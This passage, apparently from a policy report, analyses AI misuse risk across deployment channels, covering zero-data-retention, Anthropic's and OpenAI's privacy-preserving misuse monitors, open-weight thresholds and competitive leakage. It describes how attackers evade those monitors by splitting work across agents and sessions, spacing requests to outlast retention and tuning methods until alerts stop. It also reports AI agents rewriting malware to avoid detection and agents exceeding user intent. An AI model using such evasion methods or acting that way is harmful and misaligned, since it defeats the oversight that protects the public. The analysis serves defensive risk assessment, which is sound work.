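| Attempts on the ZDR service | 50 to 1,000 | 11.5 to 21 |
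| Chance of success on customer-run copies | 2% to 40% | 4 to 23 |
| API attempts that move to customer-run copies | 0 to 1,000 | 13 to 212 |

If the developer's limit is 25 successes a year, displacement is the only quantity that can by itself push the number of successes over the limit. A better estimate of detection on the API would not change the decision, even if it is easy to get.

The developer can then calculate the break-even point, the value at which the decision changes. Each attempt that moves adds 0.199 successes, so the total reaches 25 when about 60 have moved, or 6% of the API's attempts. Even if experts cannot estimate how many attackers will switch channels, they can probably say whether they would be surprised if more than 6% did. The evidence on displacement makes that hard to rule out. The developer should therefore not offer customer-run copies of this model unless it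 can make them much less useful to an attacker.

Changing one quantity at a time can miss dangerous combinations. With 1,000 attempts on the ZDR service and a 40% chance of success on customer-run copies, the total is 31, which is over the limit, although neither change exceeds it alone. The developer should also run the calculation many times, varying all the quantities at once, as the US Department of Energy does for its waste repository. Quantities that tend to rise together should also rise together in these runs.

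For every assumption, the developer should also record where the number came from, whether an error would overstate or understate the risk, and what evidence would change the number. For the 50 attempts on customer-run copies, the developer might write that three outside experts gave estimates between 10 and 200, and that the number will be raised if a leak or a court case reveals more. A reviewer can then challenge the 50 without having to accept or reject the whole calculation.

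New evidence can lower an assumption as well as raise it, provided it comes from something someone observed. The leaked source code in Kommersant's report is a fair reason to expect less from services of that kind, because researchers could examine what it did. It provides little evidence about a more capable model, or about a skilled attacker who runs one privately.

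## Limiting private deployment by capability

A developer that releases several models a year can't write a new safety argument for every model in every deployment channel. It needs a standing rule, and the obvious one is to offer less capable models in channels it is less able to observe. It should set the rule before a model is finished, because afterward customers are waiting and exceptions look reasonable.

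### Why the limit falls as visibility falls

Suppose the developer in the three-channel example accepts one successful misuse a year in each channel. If detection fails to stop N attempts a year in a channel, the highest chance of success the developer can accept for each of those attempts is 1/N.

| Channel | Attempts per year | Stopped by detection | Highest tolerable chance of success | The model's chance of success |
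|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged API | 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| ZDR service | 200 | 0% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Customer-run copies | 50 | 0% | 2% | 20% |

The model barely passes on the logged API and fails on the ZDR service by a factor of two. The tolerable chance of a successful attack is highest for customer-run copies, because few people attack them, but the model still fails there by a factor of ten. If the API's attackers switched to these copies, the tolerable chance would fall to about 0.1%.

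A rule based on capability helps because the developer can test capability before release, even for channels where it can't count attempts.

### Capability level against channel

The table below shows the decisions this leads to. They are judgements that follow from not treating a lack of detected incidents as evidence of safety, and no regulator has adopted them.

| What the model can do | Logged API | Customer-held logs | ZDR service | Customer-run copy | Open weights |
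|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't cause the harm even after hostile fine-tuning, with a margin for better tools | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Can't cause it as served, but a modified copy might | Open | Open | Open, if the developer tests any customised version | Vetted customers, if the risk is tolerable without safeguards | Closed |
| Could cause serious but limited harm; safeguards withstand expert attack | Open | Open, once tests show that the alerts work | Open only if the risk is tolerable with no detection | Closed | Closed |
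| One success could be catastrophic | Open only with strong safeguards and a tested response; otherwise vetted customers | Vetted customers, once tests show that the alerts work | Closed | Closed | Closed |

The developer should use the table separately for each harm and then apply the strictest result to the whole channel. A model that is harmless in biology but good at breaking into networks belongs in the first row for biology and the third or fourth for network attacks, so its weights should stay closed. If the developer is still unsure between two rows after testing, it should choose the lower one.

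The last row of the table rules out zero-data-retention (ZDR) deployment even if the safeguards did well in testing, because a few days of expert attacks can't show that they will hold indefinitely. A successful attack that goes undetected is tolerable only if it does limited damage and the developer has included it in its risk calculation.

### Anthropic's Covered Models

Anthropic already applies a simple form of this rule. The policy in *Covered Models* allows the company to designate a model whose abilities, for example in software engineering, scientific reasoning or cybersecurity, substantially exceed those of earlier models and make misuse more dangerous. Once Anthropic adds a model to its public list, the policy applies wherever customers can use that model.

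Anthropic designated six models in 2026: Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June, version 5.1 of each on 31 August, and version 5.2 of each on 9 November. The policy doesn't set a test score at which Anthropic must designate a model. Outsiders can't check whether the public list omits a model that should be on it.

By default, customers cannot use a covered model with zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days, then deletes them automatically unless a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them longer. Eligible customers can still use ZDR with other Claude models.

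The policy covers Anthropic's own platform, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Otherwise, an attacker could get the same model without records by buying it from a cloud company. Customers can usually limit data retention to part of their work. On Anthropic's platform, they can turn on retention for one workspace and keep zero data retention (ZDR) in the others. On Foundry, the setting covers a whole Azure subscription, so a customer with ZDR has to create a separate subscription for covered models.

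By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. If the automated systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and each review is recorded in a log they can't alter. A temporary exemption lets some eligible customers use the Fable models with ZDR, although the filters on individual requests still apply.

### Misuse that shows only across many requests

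Anthropic says it keeps records because some attacks become visible only when software can compare many requests. Its September 2026 threat report describes several such campaigns.

One was a Russian-speaking espionage operation, which Anthropic says is consistent with public reporting on the group Midnight Blizzard. The operator used AI to list targets, register internet domains, set up servers and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Other AI agents checked whether security products had detected the operator's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it was no longer detected. The operator planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations and took email records from at least eight.

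Registering a domain and sorting exported emails are ordinary office tasks, and there is little reason for a filter to block either request alone. The combination is suspicious when one user does both and the mailboxes belong to a prosecutor's office, a military college and several other unrelated organizations.

Splitting the work between agents makes each request look even more innocent. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* describes an operation, taken from the same report, that targeted about 50 organisations. One agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next, so no single session contained the whole attack.

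These cases support Anthropic's reason for keeping records, but they don't show that the policy works. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, none of which is on the list. The only misuse of a Fable or Mythos model in the threat report was a case of distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic says the safeguards on these models make them much less useful for cyber-attacks. That may be right, but the report covers activity only up to August, when Fable 5 had been on general sale for about two months.

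The cases also suggest that the threshold may be too high. ZDR remains available for models that criminals have already used to steal more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment card records. Anthropic could reply that weaker models do less damage, and that the loss of privacy from keeping records for all of them would outweigh the benefit. A developer that takes this view should show that the undetected damage these models could do is tolerable.

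The 30-day limit also leaves a gap. Suppose an attack takes 12 requests that look suspicious only together. An attacker who makes one every 15 days never has more than three on record at once. The attack then takes about five and a half months, which would deter a criminal who wants money quickly, but probably not an intelligence service.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is Anthropic's attempt to compare requests over time without holding customers' data. It announced the system in September 2026 and opened a public beta in November. EFS works in five steps:

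1. A customer sends a request to the model. Filters check it individually, as they do under ZDR.
2. The prompt and the answer go into the customer's own cloud storage, where the customer sets the access rules and can encrypt them with its own keys. According to Help Net Security, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.
3. Automated systems search a rolling window of this traffic. Anthropic says they look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. They can also pick up AI agents that go beyond what their users intended.
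4. If the systems find something, they create an alert that contains no prompts or answers. Anthropic calls this a "Safety Case", although it has nothing to do with the structured argument that engineers call by that name.
5. The customer's security team collects the alert, examines the underlying records and decides what to do.

Anthropic gets an alert too, as Metz reported, but how much it learns may depend on where the customer buys the model. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the checks and all the data stays in that company's systems.

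Customers can choose separately whether to store the data themselves, whether to hold the keys, and whether to have only automated review. A safety argument should name the options a customer has chosen, because "uses EFS" can describe quite different arrangements.

### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) has the same aim. OpenAI previewed it in August 2026 and began rolling it out in September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, PSP is available to eligible business and API customers but not on consumer ChatGPT plans.

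With the ZDR version, the customer must provide storage that it controls. Automated systems examine related interactions together, such as repeated attempts to get round safeguards, coordination between accounts, and agents that continue after a user tells them to stop. The customer gets the full alert. OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal, and may share the conversations to support its case.

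When OpenAI withdraws zero data retention (ZDR) from a customer for a particular model, it has two fallbacks. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores encrypted records on its own infrastructure and lets only software review them, unless the law requires otherwise. Under Safety Retention, which is for investigating or preventing severe risks, OpenAI's staff may also read content that its classifiers have flagged. OpenAI can therefore reduce a customer's privacy in stages as its concern grows.

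| | EFS | PSP with ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer, in storage it controls |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, if it chooses to | The customer controls access |
| What the software searches | A rolling window of traffic | Related interactions |
| Who gets the full alert | The customer | The customer |
| What the developer learns | That there is an alert, without the conversations | The alert's category and severity |
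| Who responds first | The customer | The customer or OpenAI |

OpenAI has published the technical white paper it promised with the rollout, and its documentation refers customers to the paper for details of Private Retention. But neither company's announcements give a detection rate, and no independent test of either system appears to be public. A developer that used such a system in a safety argument today would have to guess its detection probability or run its own tests.

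### Private inference

On 25 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) explains that prompts and answers stay encrypted inside isolated hardware whose security outsiders can verify. The product is at the alpha stage and has no published price, according to *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026). *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) reports that OpenAI hasn't given a date for a wider launch and is still acquiring computing capacity for it.

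Private Inference can still include automated checks because a filter can run inside the sealed environment alongside the model, which is why OpenAI sells it as the companion to PSP. Responding when a filter misses something is harder. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads this work at OpenAI, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open challenges. For example, if customers verify exactly which software handles their data, a new filter changes the software they verified. A developer that has promised to block new jailbreaks within a day needs to know that verifying the new filter won't delay it.

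### When the customer is the attacker

Both systems send the full alert to the customer, so the credit they can earn depends heavily on who is causing the harm.

The easiest case is an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, because the customer wants to know and has the records to find out what happened. Stolen credentials are similar, because the customer is a victim and has good reason to cancel the key, but the main limit is speed. In the September threat report, one intruder went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. If the software detects 80% of such attacks and customers respond in time to half of those alerts, 60% of the risk remains. If customers check alerts the next morning and are in time for only a tenth, 92% remains.

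OpenAI can respond without waiting for the customer, which should help at night and at weekends. But it would have to cut off a bank or a hospital knowing only a category and a severity. It will probably hesitate unless the severity is very high, so a developer should measure how long real decisions take before relying on a fast response in a safety argument.

An attacker can also use keys stolen from several companies. Dividing the work among ten companies might leave only a tenth of the evidence with each. Anthropic says good detection requires correlating activity across accounts, but it is unclear how software could do this across customers if each customer's records are stored separately and encrypted with separate keys.

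The worst case is a customer that is itself the attacker, such as a front company. It can ignore the alerts it receives. The alerts may even help it, because it learns which activity the software noticed and can change its methods until the alerts stop. A dishonest employee on the customer's security team would have the same advantage.

| Source of the harm | Credit for EFS | Credit for PSP |
|---|---|---|
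| The customer's AI agent | Partial, after tests | Partial, after tests |
| An outsider with stolen credentials | Partial, if the customer responds within hours | Partial, and more if OpenAI acts on the signal itself |
| An employee of the customer | Partial, unless the employee can see or change the alerts | The same |
| The customer itself | None, unless Anthropic shows that it acts on its own alerts | Very little, for cutting off access after a severe alert |

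Vetting customers makes the last case less likely but doesn't rule it out. It is also less useful when the customer is a software company with customers of its own, because the developer may have vetted only the software company.

Developers could improve both designs with fairly little effort. They could automatically stop serving the model if the software loses access to the records, for instance because a customer has withdrawn its key. For the most serious categories, they could send the alert to a third party that both sides trust and tell the customer later. They could also ask customers to let testers stage misuse in their live systems, so that detection is measured rather than guessed. Until then, a developer should treat either system as ZDR when the harm might come from the customer.

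### Lower thresholds for open weights

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* applies the same rule to the channel with the least visibility. Its writers, Concordia AI and Z.AI, ask developers to consider four things together:

- *Deployment environment.* Anyone can run open weights anywhere, without the filters and account checks of a hosted service.
- *Threat source.* A release reaches ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations at once, and the developer can't admit some and exclude others.
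- *Enabling capability.* The relevant ability is what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights, which may be far more than the released model shows.
- *Societal resilience.* Good defences allow a society to tolerate a more capable model.

The first two make the same ability more dangerous in an open model than in a hosted one. This is why the framework calls for lower thresholds for open weights. Developers then place the model in one of three zones:

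| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, including from versions that users have uncensored or trained for harm | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Release in stages, limit access to vetted people, or offer the model through an API while assessing the weights |
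| Red | The model crosses a red line for a specific harm, such as cyber-attacks or biological threats | Suspend or postpone the release |

Of the zones, yellow differs most from its equivalent for hosted models. A company hosting a yellow-zone model can check customers' identities, filter requests and control where the model runs. It cannot enforce any of these measures once it publishes the weights. So the developer can offer a yellow-zone model to the public only through a channel it still controls.

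The framework gives no figure for the lower threshold, but a developer can calculate one from the margin in its inability claim. In the invented example, where a score of 40% is dangerous, a better-equipped user could add 8 points immediately and new tools would add 5 points a year. If people are likely to use the model for four years, the developer should treat it as dangerous from a score of 12%, because 40 − 8 − (4 × 5) = 12. The threshold could be higher for a hosted model, since the developer can retest and withdraw it.

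Concordia AI and Z.AI also base the amount of scrutiny on how a model compares with the best closed models. Releases that exceed those models would get the most intensive tests and outside audits, while releases well below them would need only simplified evaluation. This saves effort when the best models are harmless, but once they are very dangerous, a model two years behind may also be dangerous and would still get the lightest checks. A developer should use the comparison to decide how urgently to test and an absolute threshold to decide whether to release.

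The framework also warns that each release in a series can look acceptable while the total risk grows substantially. This weakens a safety argument based on a new open model being only slightly better than the last one. The developer should compare the new model with a fixed reference, such as the tools available before the developer's first open release.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI followed this approach when it released GLM-5.3. It gave access first to vetted security partners, then to more people and API users, and released the full weights last.

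This order is sensible because, during the API stage, the developer can still see jailbreaks, fix them and withdraw the model, and defenders get time to prepare. If a bad result appears at any point, the developer can stop the release without leaving copies of the model in circulation.

The earlier stages of a staged release test a different product from the one that people eventually download. Security partners may find that the API's filters work well, but that result doesn't apply to a copy without filters. A few weeks without incidents on the API are also weak evidence about attackers who are waiting for the weights. For the earlier stages to support releasing the weights, the developer needs to fine-tune the model for harm during the controlled stage and state in advance which score would keep the weights closed. The framework gives no such score for GLM-5.3.

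Developers can also give copies of the weights only to approved users, an option between an API and a public download. This limits the number of attempts at misuse and allows research that requires the weights, but a single leak could make them public. A developer should therefore use this option only if it could tolerate a leak, or if the recipients protect the weights about as well as it does.

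### Isolated government networks

Some government agencies run software on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet. Developers have even less visibility into a model installed on one of these networks than into other customer-run copies. They get no automatic alerts, can't update the model remotely, and may not be allowed to know what staff use it for. Developers have said little publicly about which models they keep off such networks or how they decide.

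A government agency's air-gapped network offers some protection. Outsiders can't reach the model over the internet, and staff usually need a security clearance. The agency can also keep full records and have its own inspectors search them. These safeguards justify assuming that criminals will attempt misuse less often than with ordinary customer-run copies. They don't help if the agency itself causes the harm, for instance by using the model for unlawful surveillance. A contract can forbid that, but the developer has no way to check, and anyone who reports a violation may be breaking secrecy laws.

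The developer's strongest control is its choice of model. It can install a narrower or older model, leave out tools the stated task doesn't require, and refuse to supply a version trained to accept harmful requests. It should base that choice on the worst use it considers plausible for the agency, since the written purpose may change after installation.

Hardware could eventually give the developer some control over copies it can't see. Concordia AI and Z.AI describe early work on encrypting a model's parameters so that it runs only after an authorised decryption step. If the authorisation expired after a year, an isolated copy would stop working unless the developer renewed the authorisation, and the developer could require new tests before doing so. Nobody has demonstrated this on a frontier model, so a copy installed today should meet the standard for one that the developer will never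 get back.

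## What the restrictions cost and whether competition defeats them

Keeping a capable model out of unobserved channels causes large losses, and the developer bears only part of them. If customers respond by moving to a less careful competitor, the developer may lose their business without making anyone much safer.

### Who pays

| Cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|
| Lost sales | The developer, and customers who have to manage without the model |
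| Slower release | The developer, and people who would have benefited sooner |
| Tests before release, and repeated tests | The developer; a small one spends a larger share of its budget |
| Stored records | Lawful users, and anyone whose details appear in their prompts |
| Blocking of harmless requests | Lawful users, particularly in medicine and security |
| Withheld weights | Researchers, small companies, and people who need a model that runs locally or offline |

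Keeping records creates administrative work for a regulated company as well as storage costs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that if Anthropic held the logs, a bank would have to add it to its list of trusted data vendors, notify its own customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material. Customer-held logs avoid much of this, but the customer then has to pay its cloud provider for storage and have its security team deal with the alerts. The staff time is probably the larger expense, since Anthropic expects the storage to cost very little, according to Metz.

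Stored records can be stolen or demanded by a court. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* describes how a judge in the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect API customers with zero data retention (ZDR), so a lawful user who loses ZDR also loses protection from such orders.

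Strict filters also drive customers away. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that Fable 5.1 interrupts medical and biology questions 85% less often than before, and that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that these interruptions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. Most of the earlier interruptions were unnecessary if the new filters stop as many attacks as the old ones, but if they stop fewer, Anthropic has given up some of its safety margin to please customers. A developer should publish red-team results for the old and new filters side by side to show which is the case.

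Restrictions can reduce what outsiders know about a model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the questions.

The losses from withholding weights fall mostly on people who have no business relationship with the developer. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that some research into how models work internally requires direct access to the parameters. Hospitals may need to keep data on their own premises, some places lack a reliable internet connection, and large developers may neglect languages with few speakers. Open weights also let small companies compete without training a model from scratch. These losses are real, although Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, publishes open models and has an interest in making this case.

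A developer can reduce some of the drawbacks of these restrictions. It could let researchers study the weights in a secure facility, although that wouldn't help a clinic without an internet connection. The clinic might manage with a smaller open model that has passed the tests for an inability claim.

### The retention dispute of 2026

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule is the best recent test of whether one company can maintain a restriction that its rivals don't share. Anthropic introduced the rule with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, overriding the zero-data-retention terms some customers already had. Customers complained on social media, and *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5.

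Hacker News' *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a copy of Anthropic's help page, quotes the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe supporting the company's approach, although Anthropic chose whom to quote. Customers who wanted to keep zero data retention (ZDR) could stay with Anthropic by using a less capable model. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that the company said it wouldn't apply the 30-day rule to its latest Opus model.

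In a risk report published on 14 August and quoted by Axios, Anthropic said it expected the rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Customers had already been objecting since June. Anthropic still considered the rule essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

On 19 August, OpenAI promised to continue offering ZDR and previewed a way to look for misuse across requests without reading them. Without naming Anthropic, it said that some recent deployments had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content, which conflicted with many organisations' obligations. OpenAI's statement about the New York Times case shows that it already offered ZDR in 2025, although Engadget describes the August news as OpenAI announcing its own ZDR. OpenAI had therefore kept an existing product that Anthropic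 had stopped offering for its best models.

The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was planning to let customers store the records themselves. In September, Anthropic announced a system for this, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), and gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready for them. The early version, which followed in November, keeps the 30-day requirement but moves the records to the customer's own cloud account.

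### What the dispute shows about competition

The dispute shows that it can be hard for a developer to keep a restriction that important customers can't accept while a rival sells a similar service without it. Anthropic named competitors as part of the risk. Its most important concession was the temporary exemption. In June it had decided that these models were too capable to serve without records, but from September it served them to eligible customers without records, relying on filters that check each request. Anthropic said it wanted a smooth transition, which is a commercial reason and not new evidence that unseen misuse had become tolerable.

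A safety argument that relied on retention should therefore have changed in September. The developer would have had to show that the risk was acceptable for the exempted customers without relying on comparing requests over time, or withhold the model from them for a few more months. A written rule against exemptions would help only if the company were willing to lose those customers.

The order of events doesn't show that OpenAI's announcement caused Anthropic to change course. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* relays a report that Anthropic had been working on customer-held storage with regulated companies for months, so the work probably began before OpenAI's post. Some banks and law firms would have struggled with the original rule even without a rival.

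It also doesn't show how much business Anthropic lost. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* mentions relatively low adoption of Fable 5 but gives no figure. The retention rule is only one possible cause of the low adoption. Anthropic also had to suspend the model for more than two weeks in June, the model's filters interrupted many harmless requests, and the model was expensive.

Finally, nobody has shown that misuse moved to OpenAI. The customers who objected in public were mostly businesses with legal or contractual reasons to keep their data private, and their departure is weak evidence of where attackers went.

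Competition hasn't ended every restriction. Anthropic still offers Mythos 5 only to invited partners, although it could sell it more widely, and the 30-day requirement remains in a form customers find easier to accept. The dispute may have encouraged both companies to develop cheaper safeguards. No one yet knows whether those safeguards work as well as the records they replace.

### How much risk moves to a rival

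A simple calculation shows when lost customers defeat the purpose of a restriction. Suppose a share f of the restricted use moves to a rival whose risk per use is r times as high, and the rest stops. The harm that remains is f × r of the original, so the restriction removes

1 − fr

of the risk. If half the use moves (f = 0.5) and the rival is one and a half times as risky (r = 1.5), the restriction removes only a quarter of the risk. When fr = 1 it removes nothing, and beyond that point it makes the total worse.

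| Share that moves (f) | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 90% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 25% | −50% |
| 0.9 | 55% | 10% | −35% | −170% |

If attackers can switch to a rival that is no riskier than the developer, a restriction may achieve nothing, but it won't increase the overall risk. It can do that only if the rival is riskier, for instance because its filters are weaker. If OpenAI's ZDR service were about as risky as Anthropic's had been, Anthropic's retention rule would still have removed the risk from every attacker who didn't switch.

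The formula overstates the reduction in risk when some people keep using the model under the new rules. If their risk falls to a share s of what it was, the restriction removes 1 − fr − (1 − f)s of the original risk. With f = 0.5, r = 1.5 and s = 0.4, that is only 5%. This applies to retention, since most customers who accept it keep using the model.

The developer also has to measure f as a share of the risk, not of its customers or revenue. Suppose 30% of lawful customers and 80% of would-be attackers leave for an equally risky rival. A developer that relied on its sales figures would conclude that the restriction removed 70% of the misuse risk, when it removed only 20%. Misuse through stolen credentials, however, tends to follow the lawful customers. If a bank moves to another developer, a thief who steals its keys gets access to that developer's model instead.

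Attackers could also steal the model itself. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises the company's concern that closing legitimate routes, through stricter customer checks and limits on ZDR, makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. Anthropic doesn't claim that its current security would stop the most sophisticated insiders or states. A stolen copy has no filters, so its r may be very high. In the earlier three-channel example, an attempt succeeded 20% of the time on a customer-run copy and 1% of the time on the ZDR service. If attempts on stolen copies also succeeded 20% of the time, r would be 20, and the whole benefit of closing the ZDR service would be lost if just 5% of the attempts made there moved to stolen copies. A developer that restricts access should therefore strengthen its security at the same time.

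None of these quantities is easy to measure, but a developer can estimate r by running the same tests on the rival's model. It can then calculate the f at which the restriction stops helping (1/r if the rest of the use stops) and judge whether that much of the risk could plausibly move.

### The marginal-risk argument

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond that of models people can already use. Developers who favour release argue that withholding a model achieves little if similar ones are available. In that case, f and r in the formula are both close to 1, and the restriction would burden researchers and small companies while attackers would download another model.

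This argument is strong if anyone can already download a model that is equally capable of the harm in question and equally easy to use, because withholding another one would then protect almost nobody. But the developer has to show this for the specific harm by running the same worst-case tests on both models, as OpenAI did when it compared gpt-oss with other open models. General benchmark scores aren't enough, because two models with similar averages can differ greatly in biology or hacking.

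The premise also depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI's estimate, used earlier for inability claims, was six months to a year. The security commentator at ai.rud.is considers GLM-5.3, released in August, as capable as Mythos 5, released in June, which would put the gap at about two months. But this is an opinion without test results. The gap may also vary between harms, so a developer should check whether it would make the same decision with a lag of two months as with a lag of a year.

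Even a short lag has value if defenders use it. Suppose a new model could help attackers exploit 1,000 software flaws, and defenders with early access fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month (invented figures). A two-month lag would let them fix 190 of the flaws, a six-month lag 469, and a one-year lag 718. Anthropic followed this reasoning with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to help secure critical software. If defenders do nothing with the time, withholding the model only postpones the harm, which still has some value but much less.

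The lag also depends partly on whether the company with the best model chooses to publish its weights. If it does, the lag disappears at once, and other developers can cite that release to justify their own.

The comparison needs a fixed reference because small increments add up. If each release makes misuse 10% more harmful than the last, the harm has more than doubled after eight releases. Two developers can also each justify a new release by comparing it with the other's latest model, so that neither ever has to defend the total increase.

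Marginal risk can help a developer decide whether a restriction is worth imposing, but it can't show that a model is acceptably safe, because a dangerous model is still dangerous when others like it exist. Anthropic's August risk report covers both absolute and marginal risk, according to thezvi, and other developers should do the same. A developer that justifies a release only by its marginal risk should admit that the release adds to a risk that is already too high, and explain why withholding the model wouldn't help.

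### Rules for the whole industry

A developer can avoid being undercut if its competitors accept the same restrictions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic used this reasoning to change its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that governs its most capable models. Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if other developers match them. Otherwise it might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. It turned some security measures into industry-wide recommendations and dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't implement the required protections. GovAI notes that Anthropic didn't weaken any protections it already had.

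The leakage calculation partly supports this argument, but every developer can make it about every other developer, and then nobody moves first. The argument would be more convincing if a company stated in advance how much leakage it would tolerate. For example, it might commit to keeping a restriction as long as fr stays below 0.8, and publish its estimates of f and r. An outsider could then check whether competition had defeated the restriction or only made it expensive.

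A company that stays out of a voluntary agreement can win customers from those that join. Such agreements work best where the shared measure costs little, so customer-held logs are a more promising common standard than retention by the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have already developed similar designs. The two companies could agree on how to test these designs, what detection rate to require and when to cut off a customer who ignores alerts. It would be better to do this through a standards body, since competitors who settle terms of sale among themselves may break competition law.

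### What the law requires after release

Laws can bind companies that would never join a voluntary agreement. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to track and report serious incidents. Developers can sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI to show how they comply. The code calls for monitoring models after release and suggests methods such as user feedback, bug bounties, searches of public forums and privacy-preserving logs. It doesn't require developers to keep every customer's prompts for a set period, so they can sign it and still offer ZDR.

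The Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. The developer of a frontier open-weight model therefore still has to track and report serious incidents, although it has few ways to learn of them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law covers open weights because its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a usual deadline of 72 hours. Neither law requires developers to record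 what their customers do.

These reporting deadlines start only when a developer learns of an incident or has good reason to suspect one. This works reasonably well for a logged API, but with a ZDR service or open weights, the developer may never learn enough for the deadline to start. The laws therefore give developers little reason to prefer the channels they can observe.

A better rule for unobserved channels would require evidence before release. The developer would publish its worst-case tests, its assumptions about unseen use and the resulting risk, and an outside reviewer with no stake in the release would check them. Every developer in the market would then face a similar burden, and none could reduce it by choosing not to look for misuse. Some misuse would still move elsewhere, because the rule couldn't stop people from downloading weights published in another country. Reducing the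 share that moves would still help. If that share fell from 50% to 20%, and the alternative remained one and a half times as risky, the restriction would remove 70% of the risk instead of 25%.
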